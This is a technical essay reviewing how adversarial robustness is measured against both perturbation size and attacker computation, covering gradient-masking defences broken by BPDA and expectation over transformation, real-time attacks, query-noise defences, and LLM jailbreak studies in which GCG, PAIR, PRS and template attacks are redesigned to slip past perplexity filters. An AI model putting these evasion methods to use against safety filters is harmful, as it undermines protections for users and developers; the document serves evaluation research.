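Athalye and colleagues don't consider it meaningful to limit an attacker's computation "artificially", for example to fewer than several thousand iterations. Their example of a complete claim, which includes no limit on work, is 90% accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) against an attacker with full white-box access.

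Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary for every purpose they list: stopping real attackers, finding worst-case failures, and comparing machines with people. Attacker work matters a great deal for stopping real attackers, because they may give up. It hardly matters for comparing machines with people. If a network classifies a barely altered image of a frog as a ship, it classifies images differently from a person, whether finding that image took a second or a year.

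Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, wrote that "no reasonable threat model" lets an attacker compute 100 iterations but not 1,000. He and his colleagues softened this slightly in their 2019 paper, changing "no" to "few".

Mądry and colleagues were more open to computational limits. They asked how to train a network so that it has no adversarial examples, "or at least so that an adversary cannot find them easily". They compared limits on the attacker's computing power with the polynomially bounded adversary of cryptography. Their own first-order adversary is instead limited to the gradients of the loss, but it may take any number of steps. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

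Perplexity filters block unnatural prompts by measuring how surprising the text is to a language model, so a suffix of random tokens scores high. If the chatbot itself computes the score, an attacker has to run the whole model on every candidate prompt. Boreiko and colleagues worry that this would create "obfuscated security", where a model seems safe only because attacking it takes so much computation. They instead compute the score from a table of how often pairs of tokens occur together, which takes almost no computation. Researchers can then run strong attacks against the filter, which makes a low success rate stronger evidence of robustness.

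Their threat model still includes total computation as a layer of defence, because some attacks need too much of it to be practical. They seem to be warning about computing demands that stop evaluators from finding a weakness. A university group might run out of computing time before a determined attacker does.

Ehghaghi and colleagues say that defenders should aim at "raising the adversarial cost floor high enough to deter realistic threat actors" instead of perfect robustness. They argue that attackers have finite budgets and choose attacks by their return, so a weakness matters in practice only if exploiting it costs less than the attacker gains. The floor is the least work that any attack needs, and showing that one attack is expensive doesn't establish it.

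### Gradient masking and the defences of 2018

Gradient masking is the main reason researchers distrust defences that increase the work an attack requires. When a defence masks the gradient, the gradient is missing, wrong or too noisy to follow, so the classifier looks robust until someone finds the same adversarial examples by another method.

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, whose designers claimed robustness to white-box attackers without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that results from how a defence is built. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, each within the perturbation budget its designers had set. For three of these defences, the l-infinity budget was 0.031.

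| Defence | What obstructs the gradient | Accuracy under the designers' strongest attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | A coarse code replaces each colour value | 50% | 0% |
| Input randomisation (ImageNet) | The image is resized and padded at random | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | A second network cleans the image first | 46% | 9% |

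Thermometer encoding turns a colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. Small changes in the value usually leave the code unchanged, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues got around this with BPDA, which evaluators later applied to MeanSparse. BPDA replaces the encoding with a smooth function on the backward pass. The attack reduced accuracy to 1%, even at a budget of 0.015.

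The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against a comparatively weak attack and could not cope with a stronger one. One warning sign had been that adversarial examples made on a different network cut accuracy to 67%, lower than the 80% reported against an attacker with full access, who should do better than one without it.

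One input randomisation defence shows how badly people can misjudge attacker work. It resizes a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. Its designers tested attacks on a small fixed set of patterns and dismissed a stronger attack covering more patterns as "computationally impossible".

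Athalye and colleagues drew new random patterns at each step and averaged the gradients, a method called expectation over transformation. An attacker doesn't need to try all 12,528 patterns, because an image that fools the network under a moderate number of them usually fools it under the rest. The attack reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted a success only if the network misclassified the image in all ten trials.

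The PixelDefend paper had also dismissed an attack through both networks, partly because it would take too much computation. BPDA avoided that computation by approximating the second network on the backward pass. In both cases, the estimate was for one method of attack, and another method required less work.

Stochastic activation pruning, another of the seven defences, did raise the attacker's work somewhat. It switches off a random selection of the network's neurons each time it classifies an image, which makes any single gradient unreliable. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step of their attack and reduced accuracy to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Each step took about ten times as much computation as an ordinary one.

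Carlini and colleagues report that they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as evaluating them. Released code and trained networks would have saved most of those expert hours, so the hours are a poor measure of how well the defences protect a classifier.

Later re-evaluations found the same pattern. In 2020, AutoAttack eliminated most of the robustness claimed for Xiao and colleagues' network, mentioned earlier. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that in 2025 Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 recent defences for language models with success rates above 90%.

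### Ten times the work or 2^80 times

An attacker can make up for a tenfold increase in work by renting ten computers. If the price of computing halves every two years, the falling price offsets a tenfold increase in under seven years but takes 160 years to offset a 2^80-fold increase.

The example of one second and ten seconds therefore doesn't show that every increase in attacker work is worthless. Adversarial examples still exist for Classifier B with *k* = 80 and for the signature construction, but attackers can't feasibly find them. None of the defences in the 2018 study made attacks nearly that hard.

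Whether a smaller increase deters an attacker depends on the attacker's profit. Suppose a jailbreak costs five cents in computing and produces a scam message that earns 20 cents on average. If the jailbreak becomes ten times as expensive, the scammer loses 30 cents on each message and has to stop or find another method. Someone who wants to get past a border gate with another person's passport would hardly notice a cost of 50 cents. The increase also does little if the scammer can reuse one jailbreak for a million messages.

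The extra work a defence creates for the defender matters too. Adding one bit to an encryption key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, and the user hardly notices. A defence that runs every image through ten networks in turn may make a gradient attack take ten times as much computation, but every ordinary classification then takes ten times as much too. A company that classifies a billion photographs a day could easily use more computation on such a defence than its attackers use on their attacks.

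### One known attack or every attack

Carlini illustrates the difference with a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The known attack moves each letter back 13 places. If the designer changes the shift to 14, this attack fails, however long it runs. But someone who knows about the change can move the letters back 14 places, which takes no more work than before.

As defined earlier, *W*(*p*) is the minimum work over all attacks that obey the rules. A defence raises it only if it raises the work of every attack that would otherwise achieve the minimum, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Stopping PGD may therefore leave *W*(*p*) unchanged. Carlini observes that there are often thousands of ways to stop any fixed attack, and that well over half of the 200 or more defence papers published by 2018 stopped existing attacks.

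Cryptography sets a stricter standard than the first-order adversary of Mądry and colleagues. Cryptographers limit the attacker's time but allow any method that fits within it, while a first-order adversary can use only gradient-based methods. Mądry and colleagues argued that attackers without access to gradients have less information and should do worse. This seems to have been true for their own network, in which Athalye and colleagues found no obfuscated gradients and measured 47% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031, close to the original claim. But the argument does not hold in general. Against thermometer encoding, adversarial examples transferred from another network succeeded more often than the designers' gradient attack.

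### Attackers with a deadline

Some attackers have little time to compute an attack. *ROOM* (Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who hears the start of a spoken command to a voice assistant, predicts the rest, and tries to add sound that turns it into a different command. The attack is useless if the computation finishes after the command does. Guesmi and colleagues treat this time budget as a separate constraint from the limit on the size of the change.

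The paper that introduces the ROOM attack distinguishes the time available before the attacker sees the input from the time available afterwards. An ordinary PGD attack does all its work afterwards. A universal perturbation, one fixed change meant to work on many inputs, is computed entirely beforehand but succeeds less often. ROOM combines the two approaches.

1. **Prepare.** The attacker makes adversarial examples from several images of one class, all aimed at the same wrong class, and keeps the changes.
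2. **Choose a pattern.** The attacker compares the changes and selects the one that correlates most strongly with the others.
3. **Attack.** When the real input arrives, the attacker starts PGD from that pattern instead of a random point, and stops at the deadline.

The attacker in these tests had full access to the model. ROOM succeeded on more than 60% of CIFAR-10 images at 200 images per second. On ImageNet's larger photographs, it reached 60% at 16 images per second. On the same hardware, the attack would be fast enough to attack every frame of a 30-frame-per-second video if the frames were CIFAR-10 images, but not if they were ImageNet photographs.

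If a defence made every step ten times slower, the CIFAR-10 attack would take 50 milliseconds per image and miss the deadline for live video. Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits on computation, but this limit isn't artificial, because it is set by the length of a video frame or, for audio attacks, a spoken command.

But only the work done after the input arrives counts towards the deadline. Guesmi and colleagues report that preparation made attacks up to 90 times faster. At equal accuracy, it made PGD up to 12 times faster, which could cancel a tenfold slowdown. Faster hardware would also help the attacker. A defender who relies on a deadline therefore has to show that the extra work can't be done in advance.

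### Defences that raise the number of queries

Adding random noise to a classifier's scores makes black-box attacks harder. If the noise is larger than the effect of a small change made by Square Attack, the attacker can't tell from a single query whether the change helped. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that randomised models were the most common kind on which existing gradient-free attacks failed, and called for better attacks.

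An attacker who knows about the noise can repeat each query and take the average. Suppose two images differ by *d* in their true scores and fresh, bell-shaped noise with standard deviation *σ* affects each answer. To tell which image has the lower score with about 98% reliability, the attacker has to submit each one about

$$n=\frac{8\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

times. If the noise is as large as the difference, this is 8 times, and if it is ten times as large, it is 800 times. An attack that used to take 5,000 queries would then take about 4 million. At a tenth of a cent per query, the price rises from $5 to $4,000, which would deter many attackers.

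This increase applies only to attackers who depend on scores. Attackers with the weights can average gradients, as the attack on stochastic activation pruning did with ten per step. The defender can't keep adding noise, because too much of it changes the labels that ordinary users receive. The noise also has to be new each time, because Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can find a fixed random vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. They also warn that having a huge number of possible random choices doesn't necessarily make an attack much harder, for the same reason that attackers didn't need all 12,528 resizing patterns.

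Another defence is to detect repeated queries. The service stores recent inputs and suspends any account that submits many nearly identical images, since few ordinary users do this. If an attack takes 10,000 queries on one photograph and the service suspends accounts after 50 similar images, the attacker needs 200 accounts. At $1 per account, the attack costs $200 more.

The attacker can also avoid the long series of similar queries by starting with adversarial examples made on a local model. In Evans's experiment described earlier, the first successes then took only about two queries each, so a detector would have had few repeated queries to detect. Such a detector adds much more work for an attacker who must change one particular photograph and whose local examples fail on it than for an attacker who can choose among a thousand photographs.

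### A 2026 case: training by reinforcement learning

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by reward. Ordinary supervised training uses a loss that compares the network's output with the correct label. In reward training, the network picks a class and receives a reward if it is right, but half the time the training procedure picks a class at random instead. They attacked a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with 250 steps of PGD at an l2 budget of 7.0, fourteen times the common budget of 0.5. The supervised network kept 5.00% accuracy and the reward-trained network kept 55.77%. On unaltered images, the reward-trained network's accuracy was 88.50%, only about two points below the supervised network's.

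They attribute the difference to the gradients. On the supervised network, successive attack steps point in nearly the same direction and add up. On the reward-trained network the gradients are smaller, and each tends to point slightly against the one before, so PGD makes little progress.

Zou and colleagues conclude that reward training disrupts the search for adversarial examples without eliminating them. When they made examples on the supervised network and tested the reward-trained network on them at the same budget, its accuracy fell to 8.29%. Under the four attacks in AutoAttack, the reward-trained network's accuracy ranged from 11.96% to 16.71%, compared with 11.6% to 15.42% for the supervised network.

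Their l-infinity results support the same conclusion. At an l-infinity budget of 16/255, 100 steps of PGD left the reward-trained network with 4.18% accuracy. Changing every input value by 16/255 moves the input an l2 distance of about 3.48, so all of those adversarial examples also lie within an l2 budget of 3.5. At that l2 budget, the l2 version of PGD left 65.52% accuracy. If both figures describe the same trained network, its exact robust accuracy at an l2 budget of 3.5 is at most 4.18%, and the l2 attack missed most of the adversarial examples. The l-infinity version uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so small gradients don't shorten its steps.

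Results for a larger network also cast doubt on the l2 attack. A supervised ResNet-18 with no defence kept 46.08% accuracy at the budget of 7.0. Zou and colleagues suggest that such networks learn smoother representations, but Athalye and colleagues had found that networks with ordinary training kept almost no accuracy at a budget of 0.031, which allows much smaller changes. It seems more likely that the attack failed than that an undefended network withstood such large changes.

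Reward training alone therefore increased the work for one attack, plain l2 PGD, and hardly changed how the network responds to the permitted inputs. Zou and colleagues say that it "raises the bar" because attackers need restarts, a different loss or a surrogate model, but these add little work. AutoAttack is free to download, and an attacker who has the training data can train a supervised surrogate in about 20 minutes on one A100 graphics processor and reuse it for every image. Reward training takes about 300 minutes, so choosing it over supervised training adds about 280 minutes for the defender and only about 20 for that attacker.

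Combining reward training with adversarial training is more promising. The combination's accuracy under the AutoAttack attacks ranged from 36.27% to 32.41%, compared with 24.87% to 19.55% for supervised adversarial training. On examples transferred from the ordinary supervised network, its accuracy was 30.88%, compared with 9.53% for supervised adversarial training. This advantage on transferred examples suggests that some adversarial examples may really have disappeared, which would raise exact robust accuracy.

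Gradient masking still affects this network. At an l2 budget of 7.0, direct PGD left accuracy at 48.63%, but adversarial examples transferred from an adversarially trained supervised network lowered it to 22.56%. Zou and colleagues describe surrogates as a natural adaptive strategy and AutoAttack as adaptive, but AutoAttack only adjusts its own settings and was not designed for networks trained by reward. They leave attacks designed for such networks to future work, and those attacks could lower the combined method's accuracy further.

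## Experiments that measure permitted change and work together

An attack's success rate depends on both how far it may change an input and how much work it may use. Let *S*(*ε*, *w*) be the share of inputs on which an attack succeeds when its perturbation is limited to *ε* and its work to *w*. A measured robust accuracy gives the value of *S* at one point. A few experiments measure *S* at several points, usually by varying one limit and holding the other fixed.

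Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, ran 15 attacks on 16 image classifiers and plotted two kinds of curve. One shows how accuracy falls as epsilon grows, and the other shows how it falls with more iterations or queries at a fixed epsilon. They included the second because a classifier that falls to zero accuracy after 100 iterations resists the attack better than one that falls to zero after 10. They found that two defences could change rank against the same attack when epsilon or the number of iterations changed. The result of comparing them at a single setting, which the paper says was common practice, could therefore depend on the setting chosen.

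The two curves cover only some combinations of perturbation budget and attack iterations, because each holds one of them fixed. If the first curve is measured at 100 iterations and the second at a budget of 8/255, neither gives the accuracy at 4/255 after 1,000 iterations.

### Distance against queries

Attacks that see only the label produce a combined curve of change and work as they run. The Boundary Attack, described earlier, starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original. HopSkipJump does the same but uses some of its queries on random nearby images to estimate a good direction for each move. Both have a misclassified image almost from the start, and its distance from the original shrinks with more queries. Each point on a plot of distance against queries gives a size of change and an amount of work that together were enough to change the classifier's label for the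 original image.

On such a plot, the attack success rate is the share of images whose curves have dropped below the largest permitted distance. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) reports success in this form. The l2 length of the change could be at most 10% of the image's l2 length, and the attacks had between 100 and 1,000 queries. For a uniform mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, the distance limit is about 2.8, more than five times the common budget of 0.5. The limit is higher for brighter images. The table gives success rates on an undefended ResNet-18, for images it had classified correctly.

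| Attack | 100 queries | 250 | 500 | 750 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 2.9% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.2% | 9.7% | 33.2% | 46.9% | 60.5% |
| Sign-Opt | 8.5% | 10.5% | 11.4% | 24.5% | 32.1% |
| SQBA, with a surrogate model | 38.4% | 52.1% | 66.1% | 74.7% | 82.0% |

HopSkipJump had brought roughly 1 in 80 images within the permitted distance after 100 queries, 1 in 10 after 250, 1 in 3 after 500, and 3 in 5 after 1,000. At 100 queries it was the least successful of the four attacks. The Boundary Attack was ahead of it at that point but hardly improved with more queries.

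The images on which the attack failed within 1,000 queries probably had adversarial examples too. Changes of up to 8/255 per value never exceed an l2 distance of 1.74, and white-box attacks had already reduced the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks to almost zero at that budget. Exact robust accuracy at this distance limit is therefore probably close to 0%, except perhaps on very dark images, for which the limit is tighter.

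Park and colleagues also attacked an undefended MobileNet-V2, which had an ordinary accuracy of 93.90%, compared with 93.07% for the ResNet-18. HopSkipJump succeeded on 23.4% of the MobileNet-V2's images after 250 queries and 67.6% after 500. By linear interpolation, it needed about 400 queries to succeed on half the images, compared with about 810 for the ResNet-18. The two networks probably have nearly the same exact robust accuracy at this distance, even though the attack needed about twice as many queries on the ResNet-18.

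SQBA, the attack Park and colleagues propose, takes gradients from a ready-made surrogate model and uses queries to correct them. The query count excludes computation on the surrogate, so the table shows how many queries the attacker saves but not how much total work. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the saving almost disappeared, with success rates of 22.5% for SQBA and 22.1% for HopSkipJump after 1,000 queries.

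HopSkipJump may have dropped from 60.5% to 22.1% because adversarial training removed adversarial examples, or because it left them in place but made them take more queries to reach. A white-box attack at the same distance limit would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

### Raising one limit at a time

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet photographs. At an l-infinity budget of 4/255, the best attack succeeded on about 90% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50, but none reached 17% against an adversarially trained one. AutoAttack, which had full access to the model, succeeded on 43.84% of images against the adversarially trained ResNet-50, so each black-box attack failed on most of the images that had an adversarial example within the budget.

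The researchers then gave the attacks more iterations or more queries. These are some of the success rates against the adversarially trained network:

| Attack | Extra work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (transfer only) | 5 times the iterations | 10.52% | 12.67% |
| LGV (transfer only) | 5 times the iterations | 15.16% | 16.39% |
| BASES (surrogates and queries) | Twice the queries | 13.76% | 14.05% |
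| TREMBA (surrogates and queries) | Twice the queries | 32.67% | 37.79% |

Djilani and colleagues call the effect of both increases negligible. That is fair for the first three rows, but TREMBA succeeded on about a sixth more images with twice the queries. The starting success rates are much higher than the 1.68% for MI-FGSM and 3.56% for TREMBA that they report at 4/255, so these tests seem to have used a larger epsilon. If so, raising epsilon helped both attacks far more than extra work did.

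When they increased epsilon alone, only TREMBA's success rate rose above 30%, even at very large values of epsilon. They report that Square Attack reached a 79% success rate when epsilon rose to 16/255 and the number of queries doubled. But elsewhere they give 79.04% as its success rate against the undefended network. Even if the first description is right, epsilon and the number of queries increased together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

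Another of their experiments shows why a flat curve is weak evidence that success takes a lot of work. They ran a transfer attack called GHOST against a much stronger defended network, first with an ordinary surrogate and then with an adversarially trained surrogate of the same architecture. The success rate rose from 0.53% to 8.16%, about fifteenfold, without a larger perturbation budget. In the earlier tests, running five times as many iterations had increased successes by at most about a fifth. An attacker who only ran the original attack for more iterations would have concluded that more work was nearly useless, even though a different surrogate would have raised the success rate.

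### Adding seconds to distance

Sheatsley and colleagues put both quantities into one number. They define the budget that an attack consumes as

$$B=\ell_p+\theta\,T$$

where *ℓₚ* is the size of the change under the chosen distance, *T* is the computing time needed to produce the adversarial example, and *θ* is a weight. They tried weights from 0, which ignores time, up to 2.

"The Space of Adversarial Strategies" split known attacks into components and recombined them into 576 attacks. For each total budget, it recorded the lowest classifier accuracy that any of these attacks produced. These points form a lower envelope, the curve an attacker would get by always choosing the best available attack for the budget. The paper then scored each attack by the area between its curve and the envelope. No single attack lay on the envelope at every budget.

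Attacker work was defined earlier as the minimum over all attacks. The lower envelope is closer to that minimum than any single attack's curve, but it is still an upper bound because it covers only the attacks tested.

Comparing whole curves also avoids underrating effective attacks that never reach a chosen accuracy threshold. On handwritten digits, the attacks DeepFool and FAB cut accuracy steeply with almost no distortion, but never brought it below 1%. Ranking attacks by the distortion needed to get below 1% therefore gave both an infinite budget and placed them 136th and 137th out of 192, although Sheatsley and colleagues considered them clearly superior from their curves.

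The weight *θ* is harder to justify. It sets how many seconds count as much as a given distance, and that choice can determine which attack looks best. Suppose three attacks each produce an adversarial example for the same image, with distance measured on an l-infinity scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Distance | Seconds | Total at *θ* = 0.5 | Total at *θ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 2.10 |
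| Middling | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| Hasty | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.20 |

The careful attack has the lowest total at a weight of 0.5 and the hasty one at a weight of 2. On a computer ten times faster, the careful attack would also have the lowest total at a weight of 2, at 0.30 against 1.02. Sheatsley and colleagues describe *θ* = 2 as an attacker who cares twice as much about time as about distortion, but this description depends on the units. Recording time in milliseconds would give it a thousand times as much influence at the same *θ*.

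The middling attack never has the lowest total, whatever the weight, but it is the only one of the three that works if an attacker must stay within a distance of 0.7 and finish within 0.7 seconds. The sum also lets a short time make up for a large distance. The hasty attack may change every value across its whole range, so it can replace the photograph with a different picture, and it still gets the lowest total at *θ* = 2.

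An exchange rate between change and work makes sense if both cost the attacker money. The fraudster in the earlier example pays $20 for another card and perhaps a few cents for computing, so we can add the two. A spammer who deletes a product's name loses sales, and therefore money. An ordinary perturbation budget, however, has no price per unit of distance, so we can't compare a unit of distance with the price of a second of computing.

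Sheatsley and colleagues leave the value of *θ* to the threat model and report results for a range of weights, which shows where the choice matters. On handwritten digits, their ranking of attacks for l-infinity budgets was nearly the same at every weight. For l2 budgets, the ranking changed gradually as the weight grew. For l0 budgets, which limit how many values may change, it changed as soon as time had any weight. They measured the times on one machine with four A100 graphics processors, so the weight at which time begins to affect the ranking could differ on other hardware.

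### A fluency limit and a count of operations

Boreiko and colleagues kept the two limits separate in their jailbreak experiments. In place of an epsilon-ball, they limited how unnatural a prompt may look. Their table of neighbouring token pairs (bigrams), mentioned earlier, draws on about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. For any run of eight tokens *w*₁ to *w*₈, the bigram perplexity is

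$$\mathrm{PPL}=\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

where *P* is the estimated probability that a token follows the one before it. If every token follows its predecessor one time in a hundred, the perplexity is 100. Boreiko and colleagues required every run of eight tokens in a jailbreak to stay below 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of runs in ordinary text satisfy.

Like epsilon, this rule limits which inputs are permitted, but it doesn't measure distance from an original. An attacker may rewrite a request completely as long as the result resembles ordinary text.

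The experiment tested five attacks on ten language models with 300 harmful requests. The table shows average success rates without the limit, with the limit on unmodified attacks, and with the limit on attacks redesigned to satisfy it.

| Attack | No limit | Limit, unmodified attack | Limit, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
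| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The 1% for GCG is the average of the ten models' figures. The paper prints an average of 9%, which doesn't fit them.

The limit would have looked like an almost complete defence against PRS and GCG if Boreiko and colleagues had tested only the unmodified attacks. On Llama2-7b, redesigning PRS lowered the median bigram perplexity of its suffixes from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the limit. As with epsilon, the attacker had no reason to leave much of the allowance unused.

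The averages also combine quite different results for individual models. The limit cut PRS's success rate from 82% to 63% on Llama2-7b, but only from 97% to 96% on the newer Llama3.1-8b.

They reported success and operations together for 50 of the requests on Llama2-7b. The comparison includes a second filter, which uses the target model's own perplexity instead of the bigram table. Both filters accept 99.9% of a set of ordinary prompts.

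| Filter | PRS success rate | Median operations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.42 × 10^16 |
| Bigram perplexity | 62% | 5.17 × 10^16 |
| The model's own perplexity | 62% | 2.34 × 10^17 |

The bigram filter lowered the success rate by 28 percentage points and raised the median work by about half. The other filter gave the same 62% success rate but took 4.5 times as many operations as the bigram filter, because each check requires running the language model. Reporting only the success rate would hide this difference. The counts are for attack software that doesn't reuse intermediate results, so a well-written attack would need less computation. They also leave out the prepared material that PRS starts from.

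A stricter limit on the prompt has a larger effect. When Boreiko and colleagues set the threshold so that only 95% of ordinary text passed, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate against Llama2-7b. A stricter limit also rejects more of users' prompts. Even the original limit rejected 29.0% of the test requests when they were translated into German and 68.7% in Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English.

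### Success against operations

Ehghaghi and colleagues plot an attack's success rate against the average number of operations spent per request. From each curve they read off the number of operations at which the attack first succeeds on half of the requests. The table gives their results for the gradient-based attack GCG on 200 requests. One TFLOP is a trillion operations.

| Target model | Success within ten steps | TFLOPs to reach 50% |
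|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 20.0 |
| Tulu3 base, 8 billion | 100% | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 81% | 173.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73% | 399.7 |
| Tulu3 after DPO training, 8 billion | 52% | 521.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 36% | Not reached |
| Tulu3 after SFT training, 8 billion | 31% | Not reached |

SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on example answers, and DPO is a later stage that trains it on preferences between answers.

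The success rates in the first two rows are nearly equal, but succeeding on half of the requests took three times as many operations on the Tulu3 model. A table with only success rates would not show this difference.

Curves for different targets can also cross, so which model seems safer depends on when the evaluator stops the attack. Under PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at first resisted better than a version with extra safety training. With more computation the order reversed, and after ten steps PAIR had succeeded on 98% of requests against the ordinary model and 75% against the safety-trained one.

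Ehghaghi and colleagues write the entries marked "not reached" as infinity, meaning that the attack had not succeeded on half of the requests when the experiment stopped it after ten steps. When a certificate gives infinity, it means that no amount of work succeeds. In one of the paper's worked examples, against the SFT version of Tulu3, GCG first succeeds at the tenth step. If the researchers had stopped one step earlier, they would have recorded that request as a failure.

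The absolute numbers may also be unreliable. With the answer lengths that Ehghaghi and colleagues give, their formula counts about 32 TFLOPs each time the judge model reads an answer, yet they report a total of only 8.2 TFLOPs for a template-based attack that succeeds on half of the requests to the smallest model. The Tulu3 base figure looks low too, since one full GCG step on an 8-billion-parameter model should take over 160 TFLOPs. This may be because their procedure tests a first prompt before optimising it, so a base model that complies at once requires no optimisation. Comparisons between rows are more reliable than the totals themselves, provided the totals include the same computations.

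### Larger targets cost more to run

GCG takes twenty times as much work on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest. Ehghaghi and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models are more resistant to the attack. But the largest model has 14 times as many parameters (they say 15, presumably from exact counts), and GCG runs the target model more than a hundred times per step. The same number of steps would therefore take about 14 times as many operations. Dividing the work by model size roughly corrects for this.

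| Qwen2.5 model | GCG, TFLOPs to 50% | GCG, per billion parameters | Template attack, TFLOPs to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 40.0 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 57.9 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 57.1 | 22.8 |

After the correction, the twentyfold rise shrinks to a factor of about 1.4, and the rise from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters disappears. The correction is slightly too strong, because the judge uses the same amount of compute whatever the target. The judge can't have used more than 8.2 TFLOPs to read one answer, since that is the total for the attack that needed the least compute. If it used that much, and the prompt and answer lengths were those of the earlier GCG example, the remaining factor would be about 2.2. Either way, most of the twentyfold rise comes from the compute needed to run a bigger network.

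The success rates are better evidence of resistance here because the attack ran for ten steps on every model. They fell from 99% on the smallest model to 73% on the largest, so the largest seems harder to jailbreak with GCG, but far less than twenty times harder.

With the same correction, Tulu3 base was an easier target than Qwen2.5 relative to the compute needed to run each model. Tulu3 base is 16 times as large, but attacking it took only three times as many operations, or 7.4 TFLOPs per billion parameters compared with 40.0 for Qwen2.5.

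For the template attack, work rose only 2.8 times between the smallest and the largest Qwen2.5 model. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a larger model offers little protection against attacks that need little compute, and the success rates of 99% and 94% support this conclusion. Work rose twentyfold for GCG, but part of the difference arises because the totals include the judge's operations. The judge doesn't grow with the target, and it accounts for much of a template attempt's total, whereas a GCG step uses nearly all its operations on the target.

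The uncorrected figure is still right for an attacker who rents processors to run the model, since that attacker pays for every operation. It is misleading only as a measure of how well the model resists adversarial inputs. The developer also pays about 14 times as much for each ordinary answer from the larger model.

The pattern held on a second set of 100 requests, where the work rose 19.8-fold for GCG and 2.7-fold for the template attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues also cite Howe and colleagues (2025) and Xu and colleagues (2024) for the findings that greater model size alone does not consistently improve robustness and that more computation for the attack predictably improves its success. These findings are compatible because the first comes from changing the target and the second from changing the attacker's work.

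Models that reason at length before answering raise the same accounting problem. Suppose a target with 7 billion parameters writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer. By the usual estimate, this adds 140 TFLOPs to every attempt. With the lengths in the earlier example, a template attempt rises from 35.5 to 175.5 TFLOPs, about five times as much, and a GCG step from 218.9 to 358.9. The measured work would rise by this much even if the reasoning never led the model to refuse anything. An experiment would have to report success per attempt as well as operations to show whether reasoning helps the model refuse.

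### Work without a limit on the prompt

The curves from Ehghaghi and colleagues show the attacker's work, which a robust accuracy figure omits, but unlike that figure they have no common limit on how an attack may change a request. GCG adds only a 20-token suffix, which often looks like gibberish. The template attack may wrap the request in a role-play or encode it so that no ordinary word remains. PAIR may replace the whole request.

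On Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, PAIR needed 38.9 TFLOPs to succeed on half of the requests and GCG needed 399.7, but the two attacks did not face the same constraints. The bigram filter would probably block nearly all of the unmodified GCG prompts and almost none of PAIR's. Someone facing such a filter would have to redesign GCG before comparing its compute with PAIR's.

Without a limit, an attack can also drift away from what the attacker wanted. In an example from Ehghaghi and colleagues, PAIR starts with a request for help downloading torrents from The Pirate Bay without getting caught. After nine rounds of rewriting, the prompt asks how to set up a torrent program to share open-source software, which is legal. The target explains how, and the experiment records a success because the judge reads the rewritten prompt and the answer, but not the original request. The judge used by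 Boreiko and colleagues checks the answer against the original request, so a change of subject should count as a failure. If such drift is common, PAIR's figure of 38.9 TFLOPs understates the work of getting help with the original requests.

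## How to state robustness on both axes

A two-axis statement gives attack success for stated pairs of perturbation budget and attacker work. For a single pair, it fits into one sentence with blanks:

> As of [date], [the best attack tried] succeeded on [share] of [inputs] when an attacker with [access] could change each input by at most [permitted change] and use at most [work] on it.

Carlini and colleagues already ask for several of these parts. They want every defence to come with a threat model that states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because without one a claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The sentence adds a limit on the attacker's work and the source of the figure.

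### Filling in the blanks

The permitted change needs a distance measure as well as a number. A budget of 0.5 is common under l2, but under l-infinity it would let an attacker turn every photograph grey. The description of the attacker's access covers what the attacker sees and what the defender keeps secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and attackers cannot extract it with queries.

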